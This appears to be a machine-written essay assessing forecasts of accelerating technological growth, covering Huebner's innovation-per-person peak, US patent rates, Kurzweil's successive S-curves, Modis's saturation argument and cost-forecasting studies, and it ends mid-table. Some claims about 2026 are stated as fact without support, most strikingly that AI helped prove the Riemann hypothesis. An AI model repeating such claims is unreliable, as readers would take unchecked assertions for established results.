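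Their other objection, that the equation has no term for anything that slows growth, is stronger. Without such a term, t* can't be used to predict when growth will slow. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the hyperbola must stop fitting by t*, but it could stop a year earlier or five centuries earlier. LePoire seems to accept some of this, since he asks what determines how close a society gets to t* before its growth slows, and suggests that the energy supply matters. For example, growth might have slowed much sooner in a world without fossil fuels.

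Growth that stops being hyperbolic also does not have to level off. It can continue at a constant percentage rate, as the number of US patents has for over a century, according to Bellina and colleagues. Population growth slowed in percentage terms, but we cannot infer from that how technology will grow.

### Whether copies of software would have the same brake

Hyperbolic population growth depended on a feedback loop in which more people made more inventions, and those inventions supported more people. The loop broke in the 1960s, when greater wealth stopped leading people to have more children.

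Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that this break cancelled an approaching singularity. Machines made up for some of the lost growth, but wealth produced new researchers more slowly. AI might reverse this slowdown, because a company with an AI system that does research can spend its profits on computers to run more copies. Unlike human population growth, this doesn't require years of raising children or slow down as people get richer and choose to have smaller families.

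This is a good reply to anyone who treats the failure of the 1960 formula as a precedent for AI, because what ended hyperbolic population growth has no obvious counterpart in software. But it doesn't show that AI progress would have no limits of its own. The population formula failed because it left out a factor, and a model of AI progress could fail in the same way if it omits limits elsewhere in the feedback loop, such as how fast companies can obtain chips and electricity, or whether each discovery takes more research than the last.

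## Huebner's claim that innovation per person peaked in 1873

The simplest explanation of hyperbolic growth assumes that twice as many people produce inventions twice as fast. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), the physicist Jonathan Huebner argued that this stopped being true in the nineteenth century. He divided the number of important events in science and technology by world population, found that the ratio peaked in 1873, and concluded that technology was already 85% of the way to its limit.

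### The bell curve and the 85%

Huebner, who worked at a US Navy research centre in California, took his events from *The History of Science and Technology* (2004) by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans. The book lists 8,583 events, and he used the 7,198 that came after the Dark Ages. He defined the rate of innovation as the number of events per year divided by world population.

Huebner distinguished two limits to technology. The physical limit rules out things like perpetual motion machines. The economic limit comes sooner and rules out things that are possible but not worth the cost, such as a canal across the United States from the Atlantic to the Pacific. If the population is constant and there is an economic limit, he expected the rate of innovation to follow a bell curve, peaking halfway to the limit. Without a limit, he expected the rate per person to rise exponentially, because each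 new technology gives people more to build on.

World population has not been constant, so Huebner assumed that a larger population makes the bell higher and narrower. His best fit to the yearly data from 1453 to 2003 was

r = 15.11 × P^0.3078 × exp(−0.00001732 × [P^0.3078 × (t − 1832)]²)

Here r is the number of events per year per billion people, P is world population in billions, and t is the year. With a constant population, the curve would peak in 1832. Population growth moves the peak to 1873, when the rate is about 16. The date is imprecise because the curve stays between 15.7 and 16.1 from 1850 to 1900, and the decade with the highest rate in the data is the 1840s.

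After that the curve falls, dropping below three events per billion people in 2024. Adler (2005), in *Entering a dark age of innovation*, reported 2024 as the "dark ages point" because three was the highest rate of the Dark Ages. Huebner told Adler that he was not predicting a new Dark Age, since a much larger population would still produce far more innovations than medieval people did.

To find the limit, Huebner multiplied r by P to get events per year, then added up the events for all years, past and future. By this calculation, technology had reached 85% of its economic limit in 2004 and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038. The equation implies a limit of about 8,600 events, with some 1,300 still to come after 2004, about as many as occurred between 1970 and 2004.

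Huebner compared technology to a tree. He thought people had found the trunk and most of the major branches, such as transport and energy, and were now filling in the twigs and leaves.

### The count kept rising for another century

The 1873 peak is in events per person. By the same equation, the number of events per year kept rising until about 1980.

| Year | World population (billions) | Events per year per billion people | Events per year |
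|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.9 | 14.4 | 13 |
| 1873 | 1.4 | 16.1 | 22 |
| 1900 | 1.6 | 15.7 | 26 |
| 1950 | 2.6 | 13.1 | 34 |
| 1980 | 4.5 | 9.2 | 41 |
| 2000 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 36 |
| 2024 | 8.2 | 2.8 | 23 |

Even the fall after 1980 may come from the shape of the fitted curve, since a bell curve has to come down after its peak. Huebner told Adler that the rate was seven events per billion people, slightly above the curve. At the population of the 1990s, that is about 40 events a year, close to the curve's maximum. The data therefore show a count that had stopped rising.

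Huebner also fitted an exponential to his estimated level of technology between 1453 and 1873. The exponential grows by 0.7% a year, doubling every hundred years. Extended to 2004, it reaches 90% of the supposed limit, compared with 85% on the curve that levels off. The two curves were only about 6% apart after 131 years of supposed decline.

Events per person can fall even if the total grows exponentially indefinitely. World population grew by about 1.3% a year in the twentieth century, nearly twice as fast as this exponential. Dividing the exponential by population gives about 16 events per billion people in the early twentieth century and about 9 in the 1990s. Most of the fall from 16 to 7 would therefore have happened even if technology had no limit.

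Huebner's data are evidence against the idea he set out to test, that each person becomes exponentially more inventive. They also fit badly with Kurzweil's view that the rate of progress doubles every decade. This second mismatch comes mainly from how slowly the count grew over five centuries, and hardly at all from its levelling off. Kurzweil could reply that recent events matter more than old ones, which the count cannot show because it weights every event equally.

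Huebner's ceiling also depends on population. If population stays constant at P billion, the events in his equation add up to about 6,400 × P over all time, so a world of two billion people would eventually discover twice as many technologies as a world of one billion. If technology itself had a limit, both worlds would reach the same total, and the larger one would reach it sooner. The figure of 85% is the completed share of Huebner's population-dependent total, so it can't be read as the share of possible technology already found.

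### Whether world population is the right denominator

Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, argued that the people who produce innovations are a shrinking percentage of world population. Most people alive in the twentieth century had little chance of appearing in a history of technology, whatever their abilities. If population grows in countries without laboratories and stays constant elsewhere, innovations per person fall even though no inventor has become less productive.

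Huebner had already defended dividing by population, arguing that the alternatives would make the decline steeper. During the twentieth century world population grew by a factor of 3.77, but world output per person grew by a factor of 9.62, so dividing by output per person would make innovation fall 2.55 times further. This is a weak defence, because innovation is a large part of why output per person grew. A technology that made everyone richer would increase the denominator and count as evidence of decline.

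Huebner's argument about education is better, because education is an input to innovation. Between 1950 and 2002, American education spending per person grew by a factor of 6.12 after inflation, while the population grew by a factor of 1.90. If effort grew faster than population, output per unit of effort probably fell by more than his graph shows. Economists call output per unit of effort research productivity and include it as a parameter in growth models.

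But falling productivity does not mean that progress slows down. *Scientific stagnation*, a collection of notes on diminishing returns in research, gives a simple calculation. Suppose scientists in 2000 were half as productive as those in 1900. If their number had grown only as fast as world population, by a factor of 3.75, they would still have produced over 1.8 times as much. Total innovation also matters more for a singularity than innovation per person, because once somebody has made an invention, such as a vaccine, everyone can use it, and it does not become less useful to each person as population grows.

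### One book's choice of events

Kurzweil told Adler that the list of about 7,000 events was arbitrary and had no basis as a measure of innovation. This is a fair criticism, but Kurzweil's own chart of milestones uses the same kind of list. The nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler suggested tracking capabilities instead, such as the speed of transport or the cost of computation. He noted that some, but not all, of these have followed exponential trends.

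Huebner accepted that the choice of events was subjective, but thought the list would still be useful if its compilers had applied the same criteria throughout. His own example suggests that they had not. Bunch and Hellemans have 37 entries for space shuttle flights from 1981 to 2003, and they would probably not have given so many to the voyages of one model of steamship. Huebner argued that removing such minor improvements would make the recent decline steeper.

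John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, thought the list had the opposite fault of leaving out much recent innovation. He told Adler that progress increasingly happens "under the hood", in computing that people no longer notice. A modern car's design, supply chain and factory depend on a great deal of computation, but a historian may record only the invention of the car. *Creative Accounting* (Bailey, 2005) illustrates the point with the Model T and the Toyota Prius, which have very different technologies under their hoods.

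Huebner answered that if chroniclers of technology don't notice an innovation, it is probably minor. That may be true of a single improvement, but thousands of unnoticed improvements can add up to a large change. The price of computing fell enormously through many small advances in chipmaking, most of which would not appear in a general history. Historians also take decades to recognise some important inventions, so a book published in 2004 probably gives an incomplete account of the 1990s.

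Smart also offered an explanation in case the slowdown was real. According to *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation*, a forum post about his review (stbalbach, 2005), human innovation may saturate as incomes rise and technology satisfies more of people's needs. People would then innovate less because they want less new technology, even though plenty remains to be discovered.

Charles Murray independently found a peak in the late nineteenth century. In *Human Accomplishment*, he counted the people and achievements that reference works mention, and the sciences were most productive per person in the late 1800s. According to the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?*, Michael Woodley reported in 2012 that Huebner's series and Murray's have a correlation of 0.865. The peak is therefore not just a result of using Bunch and Hellemans. However, Murray stopped at 1950 because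 he did not trust histories of more recent work. His data do not cover the following half-century, when Huebner's curve falls fastest, and they share with Huebner's the problem of dividing by a rapidly growing population.

### Patents per head have passed the old peak

Huebner's second set of data does not depend on a choice of events or on the population of poor countries. He divided the number of patents the US Patent Office granted to US residents by the US population. This ratio peaked in 1916, though accounts of his work often give 1915. It then fell, and rose again in the 1990s, the last decade in his graph. Huebner thought the graph looked more like a bell curve than an exponential.

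According to Bailey, Smart replied that, in newer data, patents per head were back at 95% of the old peak. That seems too high for utility patents (patents on inventions), which were still at about three-quarters of the peak in 2003. Smart may have included other kinds, such as design patents.

The later figures are much less favourable to Huebner. The table divides patent counts by census population estimates. The counts come from USPTO's *U.S. Patent Activity* (2008) for the first two rows and FRED's *U.S. Granted Patents* (2021) for the rest. The early figures are ranges because the patent office's table counts foreign residents' designs together with their inventions.

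| Year | Utility patents to US residents | Per million people |
|---|---|---|
| 1916 | 40,000–42,000 | 390–410 |
| 1985 | 38,000–43,000 | 160–180 |
| 1999 | 83,911 | 301 |
| 2005 | 74,637 | 253 |
| 2013 | 133,593 | 423 |
| 2019 | 167,115 | 509 |
| 2020 | 164,572 | 496 |

Patents per head passed the old peak in about 2013 and were at least 24% above it by 2019. The rate tripled between 1985 and 2019, whereas someone who had fitted a bell curve to the data in 1985 would have expected it to keep falling.

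The rate has since declined. NCSES's *Knowledge and Technology Transfer*, part of the US government's science indicators, counts patents by owner instead of by inventor. By that count, American owners received 179,000 patents in 2019 and 152,000 in 2024, the latter about 450 per million people. Crouch (2025) reports in *The Surprising Headline of 2025* that the total number of utility patents, including those to foreigners, has been roughly constant since 2021. IFI Claims' *2025 U.S. Trends & Insights* counts 136,131 patents to American companies alone in 2025, or about 400 per million people. So the rate is still at or above its level in 1916, although it is no longer growing.

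These figures don't show that Americans have become more inventive since 1916, because patent law and filing practices changed a great deal over the period. Courts allowed patents on software, for example, and companies learned to file many patents around a single product. The same changes make patents equally poor evidence of a decline. Huebner called the patent a basic unit of technology and presented the bell shape as additional evidence of a limit, but that shape has disappeared.

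### A count from Wikipedia

Buera, Kornejew and colleagues published a much larger dataset in July 2026, in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*. They used a language model to identify the English Wikipedia articles that describe technological innovations, and to record when and where each innovation first worked and what kind of inventor made it. After removing duplicates and inventions that never worked, they had 54,079 innovations, more than six times as many events as Bunch and Hellemans list.

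Their rules address one of the problems in Huebner's data. They told the model to leave out versions of a product unless they were significant advances in their own right, so it would keep the iPhone but not the iPhone 13. A list made this way should not contain 37 space shuttle missions. The team also stopped at 1999, because Wikipedia may not yet cover newer innovations fully.

The results differ greatly between countries. In the United States, innovations per person have risen steadily for more than two centuries. In Britain they rose sharply during the Industrial Revolution and have been roughly flat since, and in Germany and France they fell after the Second World War. By the late twentieth century the American rate was about twice the British one. Buera and colleagues also report an enormous increase in innovations per person worldwide over the very long run. This does not directly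 refute Huebner, because an increase over many centuries could still include a decline after 1873.

The American rise is harder for him to explain. If inventors everywhere were running out of economically useful things to invent, the country closest to the limit should have slowed first. By the early twentieth century the United States had more innovations than any other country, yet its rate per person kept rising.

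Some of the rise could come from relying on Wikipedia, whose contributors know more about recent inventions than old ones, and many of whom are American. The team found no strong bias towards English-speaking countries when it compared its counts with patents for the last decades of the twentieth century, but that check does not cover changes over time. However, a bias towards recent inventions should also have raised the rates for Britain, Germany and France, and those did not rise.

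The dataset also supports Modis's objection to the denominator. Over the last three centuries, one or two countries have produced half of the world's innovations with less than 10% of its population. Buera's team estimates, using a statistical model of how ideas spread, that unequal access to ideas from abroad explained about half of the differences in innovation per person between countries by the middle of the twentieth century. Billions of people may have contributed little because new ideas reached them late, but Huebner's method counts their low output as a sign that technology is nearly complete.

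### The human brain as the limit

Near the end of his paper, Huebner suggests as an alternative that the limit might lie in the human brain instead of in technology. He argues that people now receive far more information than they can process, so giving them more will not make them more inventive. He lists several inventions that might raise the rate of innovation again, including better ways to filter information, improvements to the brain, genetically engineered intelligent organisms and artificial intelligence.

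The two interpretations fit the same curve but have opposite implications for a singularity. If technology is nearly complete, a more intelligent machine would find little left to invent. If human brains are the obstacle, the curve's ceiling would limit only what people can invent without more intelligent machines.

Research on the careers of inventors gives the second interpretation some support. The economist Benjamin Jones, whose work *Scientific stagnation* quotes at length, studied Nobel laureates and great inventors. He estimated that they typically began active research at 23 at the start of the twentieth century and at 31 by its end, and that they did not make up for the delay by producing more later in life. He attributes the later start to the growth of knowledge, which leaves each generation with more to learn before it can add anything new. Inventors also became more specialised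 and worked in larger teams.

The mathematical results of 2026 are the most direct evidence so far. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points (The Decoder, May 2026, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*). In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, before Huebner's peak. The same month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that they credited AI with generating the main ideas.

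The AI results show that AI could solve problems that generations of able people had worked on with slow progress. It was natural to think the remaining problems were simply too hard, but in mathematics at least, progress was slow because human ability or time was limited, and AI has partly removed that limit.

These results are much weaker evidence about technology. A proof needs no factory, raw materials or customers, so mathematics has no equivalent of Huebner's canal, which engineers could build but nobody would pay for. AI could solve every famous open problem in mathematics without showing that many profitable inventions remain. The network method is closer to technology because computers can run it, but its practical value is still unknown. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof within minutes or hours, whereas a new drug or power plant takes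 years to test.

The burst of results could also be temporary. Mathematicians had built up a stock of well-defined open problems over more than a century, and AI may be solving the ones that suit its abilities. Progress could slow again once those are solved. Evidence of a lasting change would have to include new questions and fields as well as answers to old questions.

Huebner's equation offers a rough way to check the two interpretations. It allows for about 22 important events across science and technology in 2026. He told Adler that it doesn't matter whether humans or machines produce an innovation, so AI's discoveries count. Those 22 would have to include every major proof and every important event in medicine, energy, computing and spaceflight that a future edition of Bunch and Hellemans lists for the year. If historians list many more, the ceiling Huebner calculated was too low, but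 they could not tell from the excess alone whether AI had raised the ceiling or there had never been one.

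## The reply that successive S-curves add up to an exponential

Modis and Huebner both look for a ceiling on progress as a whole. Kurzweil replies that a ceiling applies only to a particular method. Engineers can improve vacuum tubes only so far, but then they can switch to transistors, which have a much higher ceiling. If new methods keep arriving, each can follow an S-curve while the overall curve, called the envelope curve, keeps rising exponentially.

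### Five ways of computing

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil divides the history of computing into five paradigms. The first was electromechanical calculators, such as those that processed the 1890 US census. Next came machines built from relays (switches moved by electromagnets), then vacuum tubes, then separate transistors, and finally integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. Moore's law describes only the fifth paradigm. Kurzweil concludes that a new paradigm has replaced a saturated one at least four times.

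Kurzweil's plot of 49 machines runs through all five paradigms without a visible break, which is good evidence that growth in computing does not depend on one kind of component. It is weaker evidence that each paradigm followed an S-curve. He doesn't fit a curve to any of the five, and the plot can't show whether relays had reached their limit or vacuum tubes overtook them first.

Kurzweil also argues that new paradigms will not run out the way food does for a growing rabbit population, because each stage of technology provides better tools for building the next, such as chip-design software, and human ingenuity and changing markets keep producing new options. But new stages also become more expensive. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on the price of reading DNA, describes Rock's law, by which the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years. At that rate, the cost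 rises 32-fold in 20 years, so using new ideas would require much more money even if the ideas remained plentiful.

The essay includes a formula for the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Kurzweil fitted the formula to twentieth-century machines, and his later figures now allow a test of it. Computing power per dollar should have grown about 475,000-fold between 2005 and 2024 according to the formula. By his count it grew 11,200-fold, about one-fortieth as much. Growth stayed exponential but did not speed up as he expected.

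The sixth paradigm has not arrived as he described it either. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over. Manufacturers now stack some chips in layers, but computers still run on silicon integrated circuits. Much of the recent growth came from chips that do many simple calculations at once, and these chips belong to the fifth paradigm.

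### Tuomi's challenge to the data

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Ilkka Tuomi argued that Moore's law never accurately described how microelectronics developed, and that its meaning kept changing. In 1965 Moore wrote that the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component doubled every year. In 1975 he switched to the most complex chips and predicted a doubling every two years. Later writers changed the doubling time to 18 months and applied the law first to processor power, then to the computing power that a fixed sum buys.

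Tuomi also found problems in Moore's own figures. By 1975, larger chips and finer lines explained a 640-fold increase in components since 1959. Moore compared this with a chip of about 64,000 components and credited the remaining factor of 100 to clever design. But the chip he gave as an example stored only 16,384 bits, and Tuomi could not work out how Moore got 64,000.

Kurzweil replied in 2003 that the disputed figures still showed exponential growth, but with different doubling times. He had already argued in the essay that speed per dollar is a better measure than the number of transistors, because it includes every kind of improvement in design. He was right about the shape of the curve, but the doubling time matters a great deal to a forecast. Over 20 years, doubling every year gives a millionfold increase, while doubling every two years gives a thousandfold increase.

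Tuomi also thought chips had improved under unusual economic conditions that let manufacturers develop them with little regard to what users needed. If so, the trend reflects those conditions as well as the technology, and could change when the conditions do.

### How the curves add up

Suppose that each new technology has ten times the ceiling of the one before, and that their midpoints are 20 years apart. Number the curves k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The envelope is then

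E(t) = Σ 10ᵏ / (1 + e^(−a(t − 20k)))

where t is the year and a is the steepness of each curve. Moving forward 20 years has the same effect as replacing every curve with the next one, which is ten times as high. If the series is long enough for its two ends not to matter, E(t + 20) = 10E(t). The envelope therefore grows tenfold every 20 years and doubles every 20 × log₁₀2 = 6.0 years, or by about 12% a year.

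The table adds up only four such curves, each taking 20 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling.

| Year | Ceiling 1 | Ceiling 10 | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.15 | 7.4 |
| 40 | 1.0 | 9.9 | 50 | 12 | 73 |
| 60 | 1.0 | 10 | 99 | 500 | 610 |
| 80 | 1.0 | 10 | 100 | 988 | 1,099 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,111 |

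The sum grows about tenfold in each of the first two periods, although the first curve is almost flat by year 20. There is little early sign that the growth is about to end. In year 60, a fifth curve with a ceiling of 10,000 would have added only 122 to the sum, bringing it to 732. By year 80, it would have raised the sum from about 1,100 to 6,100.

For performance per dollar, a buyer would use the best of the available technologies instead of adding them together. The resulting envelope has sharper corners than the sum but the same long-run growth rate.

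Even an endless supply of new technologies supports Kurzweil's reply only if they arrive at regular intervals and each raises the ceiling by a similar factor. The next table shows the highest ceiling reached by each date in three endless series of technologies. In the first, the ceiling rises tenfold every 20 years. In the second, each rise is still tenfold, but each wait is twice as long as the last. In the third, the waits stay at 20 years, but each factor is the square root of the one before (10, 3.2, 1.8 and so on).

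| Year | Steady waits and gains | Waits double | Gains shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 60 | 1,000 | 100 | 56 |
| 140 | 10 million | 1,000 | 96 |
| 300 | 10¹⁵ | 10,000 | 100 |

All three look the same at year 20. In the second, growth never stops but is no longer exponential. In the third, a new technology arrives every 20 years forever, but the total never passes 100.

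Kurzweil expects the gains to stay large because independent improvements multiply each other, as he points out in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book. If a better circuit, a better wiring method and a better algorithm each double a computer's speed, the computer becomes eight times as fast. This explains why advances in computing tend to raise performance by a percentage rather than a fixed amount, but it doesn't determine how large the next percentage will be. Improvements also aren't always independent, since a faster processor helps little if it spends most of its time waiting for memory.

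### S-curves inside the chip

Burg and Ausubel (2021) found a real series that resembles the worked sum in *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density*. They took the densest chip of each year from 1959 to 2013, first from Fairchild and then Intel, and counted transistors per square millimetre. Six successive S-curves fitted the data better than two exponentials, even after a statistical penalty for the extra constants. The table gives the midpoint of their error range as the ceiling of the last S-curve, because the paper's main value for it is an obvious misprint.

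| Wave | Midpoint | Ceiling (transistors per mm²) | Multiple of the previous ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1966 | 18 | |
| 2 | 1972 | 350 | 19 |
| 3 | 1980 | 2,800 | 8 |
| 4 | 1991 | 31,000 | 11 |
| 5 | 1999 | 680,000 | 22 |
| 6 | 2008 | 8.9 million | 13 |

The midpoints are 8.4 years apart on average, and the ceiling doubled about every 2.2 years. Between waves, density hardly grew for at least three years. Some of these flat stretches may reflect when Intel chose to launch products, and a model with three constants per wave can fit a lot of noise. But neither the intervals between midpoints nor the gains show a clear trend, so the conditions for an exponential envelope held at least up to 2013.

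All six waves fall within one of Kurzweil's paradigms. He can therefore call the same event either a new paradigm or an improvement to an old one, which makes it hard to count how often a successor has appeared or to tell when one has failed to appear.

Other technologies also improve in bursts. In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis studied 14 technologies for computer memory, displays, printers and data transfer. They found that performance stayed flat for long periods and then jumped, which contradicted the idea that each technology follows a single S-curve. Two rival technologies could overtake each other several times or never. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012), Sood, James and colleagues turned the pattern of flat periods and jumps into a forecasting model called Step And Wait, which they tested against Moore's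 law and several standard growth curves.

This weakens both sides of the argument. A critic who sees a technology level off can't assume it has reached its ceiling, because the next jump may be a few years away. But Kurzweil can't count on a technology slowing gradually before it reaches its limit, giving engineers time to prepare a successor.

### Modis's larger S-curve

Modis accepts that S-curves follow one another but argues that the overall curve they form is also an S-curve. In one of his examples, chemists discovered the stable elements over three centuries, in four fairly regular waves that together form one large S. In the other, three waves of Italian railway building also form a large S.

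Both examples have ceilings unrelated to the waves, because nature contains a fixed number of stable elements and Italy has a limited area. Counting only *stable* elements also helps produce the levelling off, since it leaves out the two dozen or so heavier, unstable elements that physicists have made since 1940. Both series were also complete or nearly complete when Modis chose them. Any series of waves levels off once it has ended, so finished examples can't show that an unfinished series is about to end.

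LePoire, in *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, offers an unfinished example. He divides fundamental physics into about seven subfields, each with its own S-curve, inside a larger one whose midpoint was the 1920s. He predicts that string physics will be half complete in 2030 and another stage around 2180. These dates depend on his assumption that the larger curve is symmetrical, and he says nobody knows why there should be seven steps.

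His equations are more useful. If y is the share of the ceiling already reached and k is a constant, he proposes

dy/dt = k[y(1 − y)]²

When y is small, this is nearly hyperbolic growth. The percentage growth rate is ky(1 − y)², which rises until y reaches one third and then falls. So a curve can bend upwards on a logarithmic scale, as Kurzweil's plot of 49 machines does, and still have a ceiling at only three times the level where its percentage growth is fastest. Past acceleration therefore does not rule out Modis's view.

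Modis also claims that people can tell how close an envelope is to its ceiling from the life cycles of individual products. In his construction, the small S-curves last longest in the middle of the large one and are shorter at both ends. A life cycle 30% as long as the longest one corresponds to either 13% or 87% of the ceiling. He imagines a labourer who loads boxes at a computer factory and notices that the names on them now change three times as often. Because life cycles have become shorter, the labourer can conclude that the technology is about 87% exhausted. Modis admits that the example may be naive, but he uses the same method on Microsoft's Windows operating systems.

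The six waves of chip density can be used to test the rule. The third wave was the longest of the first five, taking 7.5 years to go from 10% to 90% complete. The fifth took 4.9 years, or 65% as long. By Modis's table, chip density was then at about 70% of its ceiling and could grow by only another 40% or so, but the sixth wave raised it thirteenfold. Because the sixth wave was also the longest of all, the rule would now move the midpoint of the whole series to 2008.

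Shorter life cycles alone can't show which kind of curve the successive S-curves follow. Kurzweil expects them too, because he thinks that each paradigm replaces the last more quickly as progress accelerates. Modis himself treats shorter intervals as a sign of faster change when he studies the milestones of history, where the gaps are shortest at the midpoint of the curve.

Burg and Ausubel tried a more direct method, fitting one large S-curve to the midpoints of their six waves. The fit suggests that density will level off after one or two more waves. They call this a speculative leap, and it is weak evidence because there are only six points and the gains show no clear decline.

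### Why airspeed stopped and computing did not

In the speed record for piloted aircraft, no successor took over from the jet engine. Propeller planes raised the record from 204 km/h in 1913 to 755 km/h in 1939. Propellers work poorly when their tips approach the speed of sound, but jet engines replaced them, and in 1976 a Lockheed SR-71 Blackbird reached 3,530 km/h. The record had doubled about every 15 years since 1913, despite the change of paradigm. A forecaster in 1976 could have applied Kurzweil's argument to aircraft and predicted that another paradigm would continue the trend.

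Fifty years later the speed record still stands. If it had kept rising at the earlier rate, it would now be about 34,000 km/h. That is faster than a satellite in low orbit, so an aircraft at that speed would have to push itself downwards to stay in the atmosphere.

Part of the explanation is physics. In air of a given density, the power needed to overcome drag rises roughly with the cube of speed, so doubling the speed takes about eight times the power. Fast flight also heats the aircraft's skin. Computing, by contrast, had the advantage for decades that smaller transistors were faster, cheaper and used less power.

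But it was physically possible to fly faster than 3,530 km/h. The X-15, a rocket plane dropped from a bomber, had already flown twice as fast in 1967. A successor with a higher speed limit therefore existed, but hardly anyone had a use for it. Satellites took over much of the Blackbird's work of photographing foreign territory. Concorde, the supersonic airliner, was noisy and burned so much fuel that few airlines wanted it, and it stopped flying in 2003.

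The clock speed of processors, the number of steps they take per second, also rose quickly until about 2005 and has grown little since, mainly because faster chips overheat. Manufacturers put more processors on each chip instead. This worked because many calculations can be split up and done at the same time, whereas adding more aircraft does not shorten a passenger's flight. If Kurzweil had chosen clock speed as his measure, his trend would have ended around the time his 2005 book came out.

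Modis expects demand to end the growth of computing as well. He argues that people no longer ask for faster cars or thinner pocket calculators, and predicts that computing power will fall at least 25 orders of magnitude short of Kurzweil's ultimate figures, mostly because nobody will want that much. He may be right in the very long run, but demand shows no sign of running out yet. According to *Our latest work*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, the AI company Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Unlike customers whose cars are already fast enough, AI developers have so far found uses for all the computation they can afford.

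### How well cost trends forecast

People remember the cases of computing and aircraft because their outcomes were striking. For *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected a larger sample, the costs of 62 technologies, from beer and aluminium to transistors, over periods of 10 to 39 years. For each year in the data, they fitted several formulas to the earlier years only and compared the resulting forecasts with the actual costs.

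Two of the formulas forecast well, with Wright's law the best and a generalised Moore's law close behind. Under Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, costs fall by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Under the generalised Moore's law, they fall by a constant percentage each year.

Moore's law and Wright's law performed almost equally well because production usually grew exponentially too. Suppose that cumulative production doubles every two years and costs halve every four. Then each doubling of production cuts costs by 29%, and both laws fit the same history. Under Moore's law, costs keep falling at the same rate, while under Wright's law, progress slows when production stops growing exponentially, as it eventually must for any physical product. A forecaster who relies on successive S-curves needs to know which law is right,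 but past data barely distinguish them. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the errors of the two methods are highly correlated.

The study supports Kurzweil in one respect, since it found that exponential improvement was common and partly predictable well outside computing. But none of its formulas had a ceiling, so it never tested the exponential against an S-curve. It also included only technologies with at least ten years of unbroken production data, few of which had large drops in production. It therefore mostly left out abandoned technologies, whose successors failed to arrive or to sell.

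The errors also grow with time. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The top of the range is 4 times the bottom for 2020 and about 27 times the bottom for 2030.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out why. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it moves by an average amount each year plus a random shock, and tested this on 53 technologies. In the simplest version, where each year's shock is independent of the last, the typical error of a forecast τ years ahead is

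K√(τ + τ²/m)

Here K is the typical size of a yearly shock and m is the number of years of data. The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from not knowing the true trend. With shocks of 15% and 20 years of data, a forecast for 20 years ahead is typically off by a factor of 2.6, which rises to more than 6 with only three years of data. Farmer and Lafond's full model lets shocks carry over from one year to the next. Neither version allows for a permanent change in the trend, such as the one that ended the growth of airspeed.

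Some of the steepest trends of this kind are in AI. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. It also cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of a given level of performance may be falling 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level.

If computing power per dollar doubles every sixteen months, as Kurzweil estimated in 2024, cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of only 1.7 a year. The remaining factor of nearly 15 in the 24.5-fold fall must come from better models, more efficient software and lower profit margins. Several kinds of improvement are therefore multiplying each other, as Kurzweil's account predicts, and any of them could slow down independently.

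AI price records cover only a few years, so the τ²/m term makes long forecasts from them very uncertain. The records also track the price of a level of performance that AI has already reached. That price could keep falling even if the best models stopped improving, just as flying became cheaper after it stopped becoming faster.

### The odds on the next successor

A rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised gives a rough idea of what a good record is worth. If something has succeeded n times without a failure, and a forecaster knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will succeed the next k times in a row is

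(n + 1)/(n + k + 1)

In Intel's chips, a new wave followed an old one five times. By Laplace's rule, the chance of one more is 6/7, or 86%. But Kurzweil forecasts that the computing power $1,000 buys will rise from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ calculations per second, which takes nine tenfold steps. By the same rule, the chance of nine more waves in a row is 6/15, or 40%.

Even these odds are probably too generous, because people study chips precisely because their growth lasted so long. A technology picked at random might be one whose growth ended sooner, such as aircraft. The rule also ignores what engineers know about the next step, which is the most useful information a forecaster can get. In 2001 Kurzweil could name several candidates to follow the silicon chip, including optical, DNA and quantum computing, and he needed only one to succeed. None has replaced silicon for general use in the 25 years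 since.

The distance to the physical limits leaves room for further growth but doesn't guarantee it. Burg and Ausubel cite estimates that put those limits many orders of magnitude beyond what manufacturers can now achieve. Rockets showed that speeds far above those of jets were possible, yet airliners today fly no faster than those of the 1960s because nobody has found a way to make higher speed worth the cost.

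## Saturation forecasts for computing, the internet and the economy, checked against later data

In his 2012 chapter, Modis argued that several of the trends behind Kurzweil's forecast had already begun to level off. He gave figures and dates that can be checked against later data.

| Modis's forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|
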